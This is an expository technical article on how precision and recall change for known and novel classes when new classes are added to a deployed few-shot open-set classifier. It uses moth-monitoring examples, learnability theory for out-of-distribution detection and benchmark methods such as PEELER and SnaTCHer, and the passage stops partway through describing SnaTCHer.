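# Adding Novel Classes to a Deployed Few-Shot Open-Set Classifier: How Precision and Recall Change for Known and Novel Classes

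## Known classes, novel classes and the four measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each item, such as a photograph or a piece of text, to one class on a list. Developers fix the list when they train the program on labelled examples. If an item of some other class turns up later, an ordinary classifier still gives it one of the listed names. Open-set recognition adds one more possible answer, roughly "none of these". In open-world recognition, someone also labels the rejected items, the classifier learns the new classes from those labels, and the process repeats. Both rejecting and learning can hurt performance on the original classes as well as the new ones, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately.

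In moth monitoring, for example, cameras attract moths with ultraviolet light, and a classifier names the species in each photograph. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this task, gives several reasons why species outside a classifier's list keep appearing. An estimated 86 percent of land species have no scientific description. Of the more than two million described species, only about 65 percent have a record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that supplies much of the training data. Many classifiers also cover only a regional checklist. On Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the team photographed 133 species missing from a Central American list of 636, and some of them are probably new to science. *BugNet* (Grele and Richards, 2026) points out that the most common classification models can only pick names from their initial list.

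An unlisted visitor such as a beetle is easy to tell apart from the listed moths, but a close local relative of a listed species is much harder. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUBE* that such a species may resemble only a few known ones, and that the classifier can then confidently misclassify it as one of them.

### From K+1 answers to K+N names

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP*, divide the process into steps that apply equally well to moths:

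1. Training. The classifier receives labelled examples of K known classes.
2. Detection. New items arrive from the K known classes and from N novel ones. For each item the classifier either names a known class or flags the item as novel, so it has K+1 possible answers.
3. Feedback. The classifier receives the true labels of the novel items that it correctly flagged.
4. Accommodation. The classifier learns from those labels. Fresh items then arrive from the same K+N classes, and it must name the class of each one.

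With two known species (A and B) and two novel ones (C and D), the classifier chooses among three answers during detection (A, B or "novel") and four during accommodation (A, B, C or D). Accommodation is harder because the classifier has to tell C from D, whereas "novel" is a correct answer for both during detection.

The quality of the feedback depends on detection. If the classifier identifies every photograph of species D as species A, nobody labels D and the classifier can't learn it. A classifier that flags every photograph as novel gets labels for all the novel items, but it identifies no known moths during detection. It would also waste a lot of expert time, since a person has to look at the false alarms too.

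The idea of a repeating loop appeared earlier in *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014), which defined the problem as a combination of an open-set classifier, a labelling process (done by humans in that paper) and a method for adding the newly labelled classes. Bendale and Boult count a class as known once the classifier learns it, whereas Varshney and colleagues still call it novel. Varshney's usage is more convenient for comparing the two groups, because the classifier may perform very differently on a class that started with hundreds of training examples and one that started with five, long after it has learned both.

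### Prototypes, confidence and the rejection threshold

A neural network can turn each photograph into a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, called the feature space. Good training puts photographs of the same species closer together in this space than photographs of different species.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class by the mean of its example points, which they call a prototype. A new photograph gets the name of the nearest prototype. They designed the method for few-shot learning, where each new class has only a handful of labelled examples and a network retrained on them would overfit badly, fitting the quirks of those examples instead of the class. Each labelled example is one shot, so five-shot learning means five examples per class. With one shot, the prototype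 is that single example, even if it shows an unusual pose.

Adding a class to a prototype-based classifier takes little computation. Bendale and Boult's method computes the mean of the new class's labelled examples and appends it to the list of means, leaving the feature space unchanged. The alternative is to train the network further on the new examples, which can improve the features but risks catastrophic forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier classes.

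"Few-shot" can describe the known classes or only the novel ones. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) defines few-shot open-set recognition as a task in which the known classes have only a few examples each and the classifier must reject everything else. A moth classifier may instead have thousands of photographs of its known species and five of each novel one. Weak prototypes for the known classes are a much bigger problem in the first case.

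A nearest-prototype rule alone never rejects an item. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Managing the unknown*, that a closed-set classifier divides the whole feature space among its known classes, so any unknown item falls in the region of one of them. To reject items, the classifier needs a score and a threshold below which it flags an item as novel.

One common score is softmax confidence. Softmax converts the distances $d_1, \dots, d_K$ between an item and the K prototypes into numbers that add up to one:

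$$p(k) = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d_j}}$$

The largest of these numbers is the confidence. Bendale and Boult object that it can be close to one for an item that is far from every known class. For example, if the prototypes of species A and B lie at 0 and 2 on a line and softmax uses squared distances, an item at 0.5 gets a confidence of 88 percent for A. An item at −10 is nothing like either species, but its confidence for A is practically 100 percent, because its squared distances are 100 and 144 and softmax depends only on the difference between them.

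Their own method uses the distance directly. The score for a class is proportional to $1 - d/\tau$, where $d$ is the ordinary (unsquared) distance to the class mean after a learned linear transformation and $\tau$ is a cutoff. The method flags an item when no class scores above zero. With $\tau = 1.5$ and no transformation, the item at 0.5 stays in A and the item at −10 is flagged. The cutoff limits open-space risk, roughly the danger of assigning regions far from any training example to a known class, but it doesn't help with a new moth whose features land right next to the prototype of species A.

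Softmax confidence is still a standard score for networks, including those without prototypes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline but warned that it is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. A threshold on this score still works as long as novel items mostly score lower than known ones, even if a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of being right.

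### Precision and recall from one table

Suppose the moth classifier processes 200 photographs: 120 of species A, 30 of species B and 50 of species not on its list. The table below, called a confusion table or confusion matrix, uses invented numbers to compare the classifier's answers with the truth.

| Classifier's answer | Truly A | Truly B | Truly novel | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 108 | 2 | 5 | 115 |
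| B | 2 | 18 | 5 | 25 |
| Flagged as novel | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 50 | 200 |

Precision starts from the answers and recall starts from the truth. In the terms of Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, precision estimates the probability that an answer is correct given that the classifier gave it, and recall estimates the probability that the classifier gives the correct answer given the item's true class. The table yields four measures:

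- Known precision: the classifier named 140 photographs as A or B, and 126 of those names are correct, which is 90 percent.
- Known recall: 150 photographs truly show A or B, and the classifier named 126 of them correctly, which is 84 percent.
- Novel precision: the classifier flagged 60 photographs, of which 40 are truly novel, or 67 percent.
- Novel recall: 50 photographs are truly novel and the classifier flagged 40 of them, or 80 percent.

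Different users care about different measures. An ecologist who counts species A needs high known precision. Someone looking for undescribed species needs high novel recall, but low novel precision means they spend more time reviewing false alarms (here, 20 of the 60 flagged photographs).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, $2PR/(P+R)$. It is 87 percent for the known classes in the table and 73 percent for the novel ones. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so trivial strategies score low. If the classifier flagged all 200 photographs as novel, novel recall would be 100 percent and novel precision 25 percent. Their plain average would be 62.5 percent, but F1 would be 40 percent.

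The known measures above are calculated by adding the counts for A and B before dividing, which papers often call pooling or micro averaging. A macro average computes the measure for each class first, then gives every class equal weight. Recall is 90 percent for A (108 of 120) and 60 percent for B (18 of 30), so macro recall is 75 percent, compared with a pooled 84 percent. Macro precision is 83 percent, compared with a pooled 90 percent. Species A has four times as many photographs as B, so it dominates the pooled figures. This difference matters a lot for insects. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) describes insect data as long-tailed, meaning that a few species have many images and most have few.

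Pooled over all three possible answers, precision, recall and F1 all equal the accuracy of 83 percent (166 of 200 correct). *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so the totals of false positives and false negatives match. They stop matching once the calculation leaves out the novel class, which is why known precision and known recall differ in the example.

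Macro F1 has two common formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other, used in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. The two formulas give almost the same result for A and B (about 79 percent), but Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 50 percentage points. The "overall" figures in the accommodation tables of Varshney and colleagues follow a variant of the second formula. Although their text mentions a micro F1, overall precision and recall are plain averages of the known and novel values, and overall F1 is the harmonic mean of those two averages.

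Researchers also disagree about whether to score the novel class during detection. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) argues against treating all unknown classes as one extra class, because the classifier had no examples of such a class to learn from and counting its rejections as true positives "makes no sense". It favors computing precision and recall over the known classes only. Novel items mistaken for known ones still lower that precision, which would be 97 percent instead of 90 without the ten novel photographs assigned to A or B. The objection is reasonable if the only goal is to protect the known classes. It is much weaker when the flagged items are the source of new training data, because novel recall then determines how many examples the classifier can learn from.

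After accommodation, each novel class has its own row and column, and the novel measures are averages over those classes, so they are not comparable with the detection measures of the same name. A classifier that flagged every photograph of C and D would have perfect novel recall in detection. If it then labeled every C as D and every D as C, its novel recall in accommodation would be zero.

### Four ways in which novelties can grow

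A claim that performance falls or rises "as novelties grow" can refer to at least four different changes.

The classifier may flag more items as novel while the incoming stream stays the same. Varshney and colleagues rank all items by confidence and flag the least confident ones, for a range of cutoffs. As the cutoff moves to flag more items, novel recall in detection can only rise or stay level, known recall can only fall or stay level, and precision can rise or fall.

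There may be more novel classes. This could mean more classes that the classifier has learned, or more that are still unknown, and Bendale and Boult keep the two apart by adding classes step by step while holding the number of unknown classes fixed. For the unknown ones, some papers report "openness", which *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021) gives as

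$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2T}{E + R}}$$

where T is the number of classes in the training data, E the number that turn up in testing and R the number the classifier should recognise. With two known classes and two unknown ones, T and R are 2, E is 4 and openness is 0.18. With ten unknown ones it is 0.47. The formula counts classes and ignores how many items each one has.

Each novel class may come with more examples. Bhatti, Karakay and Das (2025), in *Open Horizons*, for instance, compare 1, 5 and 10 shots.

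Finally, the base rate of novel items, meaning their share of the stream, may rise. Chaudhari and Wald (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, study the size of the novel class and say that earlier work had not explored its influence extensively. The base rate can change precision without any change in the classifier. Suppose the novel column of the table doubles, so that 100 of 250 photographs are novel, and the classifier makes the same proportion of errors on them. Both recalls stay the same. Known precision falls from 90 to 84 percent, because twice as many novel moths are classified as A or B, and novel precision rises from 67 to 80 percent.

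Studies vary different quantities among these, and the quantities are linked. In the setup of Varshney and colleagues, flagging more items usually produces more feedback, so the novel classes gain shots, and some may get their first example. Raising the base rate at a fixed threshold has a similar effect. A benchmark that gives the classifier exactly five labelled examples of every new class removes this link and the possibility that detection misses a class entirely. Five-shot results therefore don't directly predict what happens when the five shots must come from a camera's own detections, and a curve over the number of flagged items doesn't show what happens when new species become more common.

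## What probability and learning theory predict

Some changes in precision and recall follow from arithmetic for any classifier. Others depend on how well the classifier's scores separate known items from novel ones. Learning theory gives conditions under which a classifier can learn that separation from known classes alone.

### Flagging more items

Suppose a stream contains $n_K$ known-class items and $n_N$ novel ones. At a given rejection threshold the classifier flags $F$ items, of which $V$ are truly novel. It accepts the other $A$ items and names $C$ of them correctly. Then:

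$$\text{known precision} = \frac{C}{A}, \quad \text{known recall} = \frac{C}{n_K}, \quad \text{novel precision} = \frac{V}{F}, \quad \text{novel recall} = \frac{V}{n_N}$$

Raising the threshold moves a further group of items from accepted to flagged. $V$ can't shrink and $C$ can't grow, and the denominators of the two recalls are fixed, so novel recall never falls and known recall never rises. The precisions depend on who is in the group:

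- Novel precision rises if the share of novel items in the group is above the current novel precision, and falls if it is below.
- Known precision rises if the share of correctly named items in the group is below the current known precision, and falls if it is above.

The table applies this to an invented stream of 10,000 known-class and 10,000 novel items.

| Flagged | Novel among them | Accepted and named correctly | Known precision | Known recall | Novel precision | Novel recall |
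|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 8,700 | 44% | 87% | none | 0% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 8,100 | 54% | 81% | 80% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 6,975 | 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 15,000 | 9,500 | 4,300 | 86% | 43% | 63% | 95% |

Between the second and third rows, the classifier flags another 5,000 items as novel. Of these, 3,500 (70 percent) are novel, which is below the second row's novel precision of 80 percent, so novel precision falls. Only 1,125 (22.5 percent) had been assigned the correct known class, well below the second row's known precision of 54 percent, so removing them from the known predictions raises known precision.

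Some of the low figures would be low for any detector. With 5,000 flags and 10,000 novel items, at least 5,000 novel items remain among the 15,000 accepted ones, so novel recall can be at most 50 percent and known precision at most 67 percent. In the row with 10,000 flags, these limits disappear and precision equals recall, because the number of flags equals the number of novel items.

The steady fall in novel precision depends on the score separating novel photographs from known ones reasonably well. If the score were random, every group would have the same mixture of known and novel photographs, and on average both precisions would stay constant while known recall fell. Novel precision can also rise at first if the lowest-scoring photographs are mostly blurred pictures of known moths and the novel species score just above them.

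A designer can treat naming and rejecting as separate choices. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best classifier for the known classes alone is still an optimal naming rule when the designer also sets limits on true and false positive rates, or on precision and recall. The rejection score is the hard part because the ideal score depends on how novel items are distributed, and the designer has no examples of them.

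### The base rate

Half of the invented stream is novel, which is far more than most users would expect to see. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the novel recall and $q$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of known-class items that the classifier flags. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{novel precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}$$

At 10,000 flags, $r$ is 75 percent and $q$ is 25 percent. If these rates stay the same but only 1,000 of the 20,000 items are novel, the classifier flags 750 novel items and 4,750 known-class items, so novel precision falls from 75 percent to about 14 percent. A reviewer would then check about seven flagged items for each novel one, up from about 1.3.

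Precision for known classes rises from 70 to 91 percent. The classifier would be better for an ecologist counting listed species but much worse for one searching for unlisted species.

Restoring novel precision to 75 percent without losing novel recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 25 percent to about 1.3 percent. Flagging fewer items is an easier way to raise precision, but it leaves fewer novel items to label.

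*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the unknown base rate among the field's core challenges. (Theory papers usually call detecting items from a distribution absent in training "out-of-distribution detection".) Researchers often avoid the problem by reporting AUC, the probability that a random known-class item scores above a random novel one, with ties counting half. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. That makes it good for comparing scores, but a user can't work out from AUC alone how many flags will be false alarms, because it would be identical in the two streams above, where novel precision is 75 and 14 percent.

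A model can also include a prior on how often new classes appear. Under one such prior, the Chinese restaurant process, a new class becomes less likely as items accumulate.

### Adding a class while the scores stay fixed

Suppose each class $j$ has a score $s_j(x)$ for item $x$, and the classifier gives $x$ the name $j$ if two conditions hold: $s_j(x)$ is at least the threshold $t$, and it is higher than the score of every other class. Now add a class $m$ without changing the existing scores or $t$. To receive the name $j$, an item must still meet both conditions, and it must also satisfy $s_j(x) > s_m(x)$. Every item that gets the name $j$ afterwards therefore got it before. In particular, the number of correctly named items of class $j$ can't go up, and neither can its recall. (Ties make no difference if the classifier breaks them in a fixed order.)

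A frozen network with fixed prototypes meets these conditions if the score falls with distance from the prototype. The argument also applies to novel classes after they are added. For example, after a species is added from five photographs, each class added later can only lower that species' recall on a fixed set of test items or leave it unchanged.

Adding a class can raise or lower a known class's precision. In the earlier confusion table, species A has a precision of 94 percent (108 of 115) and a recall of 90 percent (108 of 120). If four of the seven photographs wrongly labeled A and one of the correctly labeled ones move to the new class, precision rises to 97 percent (107 of 110) and recall falls to 89 percent. If 20 correctly labeled photographs move and no others do, precision falls to 93 percent (88 of 95) and recall to 73 percent. The first case is the better outcome because the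 new class gains photographs that really show the new species.

The number of flagged items also can't rise, because an old item either keeps its status or moves to the new class. A known moth that the classifier wrongly flagged before may now get a wrong name, which is arguably worse because nobody reviews it.

Softmax confidence is not fixed in this sense, because adding a class adds a term to its denominator, which lowers the confidence of every old class by the same factor. Bendale and Boult warn that these shifting values are hard to interpret. In the earlier example, with prototypes A at 0 and B at 2, an item at 0.5 had a confidence of 88 percent for A. Adding a prototype C at −1 lowers this to 79 percent, so a threshold of 80 percent now flags an item that the classifier previously assigned to A. Old-class recall still can't rise, because the order of the old classes stays the same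 and their confidences only shrink, but the number of flagged items can now increase.

The proof does not apply to retraining, because retraining changes $s_j$. If the network learns a wing pattern to recognise species C, the same feature might help it distinguish A from B, and recall for A could rise. Recall for A could also fall a lot through catastrophic forgetting. The proof also does not cover recomputing an old prototype from extra labels, which also changes $s_j$, or lowering the threshold, which recovers some wrongly flagged known items. It therefore shows only that adding classes to a frozen system can't improve old-class recall, not whether retraining is better than freezing.

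How fast does accuracy fall as the list of classes grows? Zheng (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, gives a formula for classifiers that never reject. It assumes that classes are independent draws from one population and that the classifier learns each class's scoring function independently. Let $U$ be the probability that a randomly drawn rival class scores below the true class of an item. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ rivals, so

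$$\text{expected accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\left[U^{k-1}\right]$$

If $U$ is 0.99 for every item, accuracy is 91 percent with 10 classes and 37 percent with 100. If instead $U$ is 1 for half of the items and 0.98 for the other half, accuracy is 92 percent with 10 classes but 57 percent with 100. So if a pilot study reports only its accuracy with a few classes, accuracy with many classes could still fall anywhere in a wide range. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) introduces a neural network that predicts accuracy from the raw scores and the accuracies at several class counts. Its predictions were better overall than those of the methods it was compared with.

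Few-shot additions fit Zheng's assumptions poorly. A prototype from five examples is noisier than one from several hundred, so the scores for old and new classes differ in quality. The species found after deployment may also be rarer, or more similar to each other, than the original ones.

### Open-space risk

Nothing so far restricts how the scores are chosen. Open-space risk is an attempt to define what makes a score good when no novel examples are available. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), Scheirer and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, as a balance between this risk and ordinary error on the training data. Bendale and Boult adapt their definition. They place a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$ around every known training example, and a large ball $S_o$ around all of them. Open space $\mathcal{O}$ is the part of $S_o$ outside the small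 balls. A recognition function $f_y$ is positive where the classifier accepts class $y$. Its open-space risk $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)$ is its integral over open space divided by its integral over all of $S_o$. If $f_y$ only takes the values 0 and 1, this is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Training then minimises $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance.

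Suppose the examples lie on a line, the small balls around those of species A cover −1 to 1, the balls around those of species B cover 1 to 3, and $S_o$ runs from −10 to 10. Let $f$ be 1 wherever the classifier assigns the label A and 0 elsewhere. With prototypes at 0 and 2, a nearest-prototype rule labels everything from −10 to 1 as A. Nine of these 11 units are open space, so the risk is 82 percent. A distance cutoff of 1.5 limits A to the region from −1.5 to 1 and reduces the risk to 20 percent. A cutoff of 1 reduces the risk to zero, but the classifier then rejects a real specimen of A at −1.2.

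The first algorithm built on this idea, the 1-vs-Set machine, modified a support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel boundary and accepted only items in the slab between the two. The penalty includes the ratio of the slab's width to the width the class's examples need, plus the inverse of that ratio, so it grows when the slab is too wide or too narrow. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that a slab still extends without limit along its length, so some open-space risk remains.

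Later work by Scheirer's group required the probability of membership to decrease as an item moves away from the known data, a property that *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* calls compact abating probability. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on any non-negative weighted sum of such functions can reduce open-space risk to zero, and that this still works after a linear transformation of the features. Their nearest non-outlier algorithm relies on both results. They acknowledge that at the zero-risk threshold the classifier may hardly generalise beyond its training examples, and that any risk remaining after projecting to fewer dimensions can be exponentially larger in the original space.

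*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that the closed-ball definition of open space suits only a few shallow models, and instead defines open space by a deep network's activations. A point in the accepted region counts as open if its activation is lower than that of any known training example, with some margin.

Open-space risk also measures volume rather than an error rate, so a close relative of species A that lands inside A's balls adds nothing to it. Precision and recall, by contrast, depend on where items fall. The radius $r$ matters a lot with few examples, because five small balls leave most of a real species in open space, while five large ones take in its neighbours.

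### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues (2022) ask whether a classifier trained only on known classes can learn to detect items from any other class. They consider a set of possible situations, each pairing a known distribution with a novel one. They call detection learnable for that set if some algorithm, given $n$ known-class examples, achieves an expected loss within $\epsilon(n)$ of the lowest achievable in every situation, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The loss covers both misclassified known items and undetected novel ones.

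In ordinary supervised learning, a simple enough family of classifiers is learnable whatever the distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that detection has no such guarantee. Their main necessary condition concerns the best achievable loss at each base rate $\alpha$:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R^{\text{in}}$ is the loss on known items, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the loss on novel items, and $h$ ranges over the available classifiers. In words, a single classifier must be able to do about as well on each group as a classifier chosen for that group alone.

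Overlap between known and novel classes violates this condition. Suppose 10 percent of known moths and 10 percent of novel ones produce indistinguishable photographs, and all the other photographs are easy to classify. A classifier that flags every novel item has zero loss on novel items, and one that names every known moth correctly has zero loss on known items, so the right-hand side is zero. But no classifier can do both. Accepting the ambiguous photographs gives an error of $0.1\alpha$, and flagging them gives an error of $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting them is much better at a base rate of 5 percent (an error of 0.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent), and flagging them is much better at 95 percent. Without novel items or the base rate, a learner can't determine which choice is better, however many photographs of known moths it has.

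Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector trained on 15,000 to 25,000 examples. Its loss is linear in $\alpha$ because the classifier is fixed. The best achievable loss is nonlinear under overlap but linear when there is no overlap, so in the latter case the detector has a chance of approaching it.

Removing the overlap is not enough, however. The team also proves impossibility for the set of all non-overlapping situations when the family of classifiers has finite VC dimension (a measure of how many points it can label in every possible way) and can accept infinitely many points. They do find some favourable cases:

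- The feature space contains finitely many points and the network is large enough. This covers all non-overlapping situations.
- There are finitely many possible known distributions in a bounded feature space, and the classifiers satisfy a compatibility condition: for each known distribution, one classifier is nearly optimal on the known items and on every novel distribution that might accompany them. This condition is both necessary and sufficient.
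- Known and novel items are at least some distance $\tau$ apart, again in a suitably limited feature space. Fang and colleagues call this the far case. Handwritten digits against photographs of textures would be an example.

The 2024 paper also leaves open the near case, where the two groups look alike. A local relative of a listed moth is much closer to this case.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability, which Fang and colleagues use, requires one sample size that is sufficient for every situation in the set. Non-uniform learnability lets the required sample size depend on the situation, with no upper limit. Non-overlap alone is too weak even under the relaxed definition, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many situations. No learning rule can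 guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all of them, which is 25 percent when half the items are novel. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a simple family of classifiers is sufficient whenever it contains a perfect one. The counterexample is a very simple family, in which each classifier accepts every point of an interval except one.

The positive results need extra assumptions. If a gap of known size $\tau$ separates known from novel items, detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable if the region of known items also has a bounded diameter. The same is true without a gap if there is a limit on how abruptly either density can change, since little probability can then lie right next to the border. This gives some hope for detecting novel items that are close to known ones, but only if the two still don't overlap and the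 limits are known in advance.

Their method for the gap case shows that, with few examples, such a guarantee can hold even when the classifier is of little use. The classifier accepts an item only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. No novel item can be that close, so novel recall is 100 percent even with one example, but the classifier may also reject many known items. Suppose, as a simplification, that a random example of a species has a 10 percent chance of lying within $\tau$ of any given photograph of it. With $n$ examples the classifier accepts a share of $1-0.9^n$ of the species, which is 10 percent with one example, 41 percent with five and 99.5 percent with 50. The guarantee holds in all three cases, but with five examples a moth classifier would still reject 59 percent of a known species. In many dimensions, covering a region with balls of radius $\tau$ can take an enormous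 number of examples.

Fang and colleagues give a rate for some of their favourable cases, close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as many examples. Because the rate includes an unspecified constant, it can't be turned into a figure for five-shot learning. A moth classifier with thousands of photographs of its original species has a large $n$ for its first round of detection, so the theory is more relevant to that round than to a classifier with only five photographs of each species.

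### From detecting classes to adding them

Detection also matters after the new classes have joined. In class-incremental learning, a classifier learns batches of classes one after another and must then choose among all of them without being told which batch an item comes from. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the prediction into two factors:

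$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of batch } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{batch } k, x)\; P(\text{batch } k \mid x)$$

If the classifier gives the right batch a probability of 60 percent and the right species within that batch 90 percent, the species gets 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, overall. Kim and colleagues measure performance with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so if the loss within the batch is at most $\epsilon$ and the batch loss is at most $\delta$, the total loss is at most $\epsilon + \delta$.

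Choosing the batch is closely related to novelty detection, because items from every other batch are novel relative to this one. If each batch has its own detector, the probability of a batch can be computed by dividing its detector's probability by the sum over all detectors. Kim and colleagues prove that good detectors then yield good batch predictions. They also prove the converse, that a good overall classifier implies that good within-batch predictions and good detectors exist, so good detection is necessary even for a method that has no explicit detector.

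The bound gets weaker as batches accumulate. Suppose every detector assigns 95 percent probability to the correct answer about whether an input belongs to its batch. With two batches, the right one gets 95 percent after the scores are divided by their sum. With ten batches, the nine other detectors contribute 5 percent each, and the right batch gets only 68 percent (0.95 out of 1.40). With 20, it gets 50 percent. The right batch still has the highest score in this example, but each added batch is another chance for an overconfident detector to exceed it.

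The team's experiments broadly support the link. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs split into ten batches of ten classes, they took HAT, a method that protects the parts of the network used by earlier batches, and trained it with a stronger detection technique. Average AUC rose from 78 to 85 percent and final accuracy from 41 to 63 percent. The new technique also raised within-batch accuracy from 84 to 92 percent, which explains part of the gain in final accuracy, but better detection probably explains most of it. Dividing final accuracy by within-batch accuracy shows that, of the images classified correctly within their own batch, about 49 percent were also classified correctly across all batches before the change and 69 percent after it.

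Even here, a higher AUC does not always mean higher accuracy. Another method in the comparison, LwF, had a higher AUC than the replay method DER++ (88 against 86 percent) but much lower accuracy (45 against 54 percent), which Kim and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards later batches. A detector can rank items well even if its scores are on a different scale from the other detectors' scores. This is a serious concern for few-shot additions, because the old detectors may be trained on hundreds of examples and the new ones on five.

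The 2022 theorems assume that classes and batches don't overlap, and they describe a classifier after training. According to the paper, the theory "gives no guidance on how to do it". The basic theory covers only items from batches already learned, and *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) extends it to items that belong to none of those batches.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* that class-incremental learning is learnable if detection is learnable for each batch, the classifier forgets nothing, and the family of classifiers contains a perfect one. They cite Fang and colleagues for the learnability of detection, so the same restrictions on overlap and on the range of situations apply. They also point to methods such as HAT, which can prevent forgetting within each batch.

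However, the error bound for $T$ equally weighted batches is $T$ times the bound for a single batch, so a 5 percent bound becomes 50 percent after ten batches. This is a worst case, and actual errors may grow much more slowly. The proof also lets the number of examples go to infinity. The CIFAR-100 experiments, with 500 training images per class, are closer to that limit than a few-shot classifier is. With five images per class, the single-batch bound may be too loose to be useful even before it is multiplied by $T$.

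## Tests of rejecting unknown classes from a few examples

Learning theory gives no error rate for a classifier with five examples per class, so researchers have to measure it. Most use the same test, which Huang, Ma and colleagues describe in *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2022). Each task has five known classes with one or five labelled examples each. The classifier receives 75 test images from those classes (15 per class) and 75 from five other classes, for which it has no examples. It should classify the first 75 and reject the rest. Researchers average the results over 600 random tasks.

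Researchers often run this test on miniImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They train the network on 64 classes, tune it on 16, and draw the test tasks from the remaining 20. So even the known classes in a task are new to the network, and each prototype comes from one or five images. A moth classifier gets closer to this situation as species added from a few photographs make up more of its list.

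Papers usually report two scores, accuracy and AUC (which they call AUROC). Accuracy is the share of known-class images that the classifier names correctly with the reject option switched off. Guessing gives 20 percent accuracy and an AUC of 50 percent. Neither score uses a threshold, so neither gives precision or recall at a particular threshold.

### How the main methods reject

Prototypical networks, the nearest-prototype method described earlier, reach a one-shot accuracy of 64 percent on miniImageNet but an AUC of 52 percent. Training a network only to tell classes apart evidently does little to help it reject unknown classes.

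Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, therefore make rejection part of the training. Their method, PEELER, builds many practice tasks from the training classes:

1. It picks a few classes at random, takes a few examples of each and computes the class means.
2. It picks test images from these classes and from some other training classes, which stand in for novel ones.
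3. It adjusts the network to raise the probability of the right class for the known images, and to spread the probability evenly over the classes for the stand-ins.

The training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{known}} L_c + \lambda \sum_{\text{stand-ins}} L_o$$

where $L_c$ is the usual classification loss, $L_o$ is low when the probabilities are even, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With five classes, the ideal output for a novel image is 20 percent for each. In use, PEELER rejects an image if its highest class probability is below a threshold. It also treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and uses a form of the Mahalanobis distance, in general $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the features vary a lot anyway. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (2022) objects that the covariance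 matrix takes a lot of time to compute, and uses cosine distance instead.

Equal probabilities across the known classes are an odd target for some novel images. For example, a cat looks much more like a dog than like a truck, as Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*. A moth that closely resembles one listed species poses the same problem. In *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021) found another weakness, which is that results depended heavily on the choice of stand-in classes.

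Jeong and colleagues' own method, SnaTCHer, needs no stand-ins. It uses a function $T$ that takes all the prototypes of a task together and makes them easier to tell apart. For each image, SnaTCHer:

1. finds the nearest class;
2. makes a copy of the set of prototypes in which the image's features replace that class's prototype;
3. applies $T$ to the original set and to the copy;
4. adds up the distances between corresponding members of the two results, and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold.

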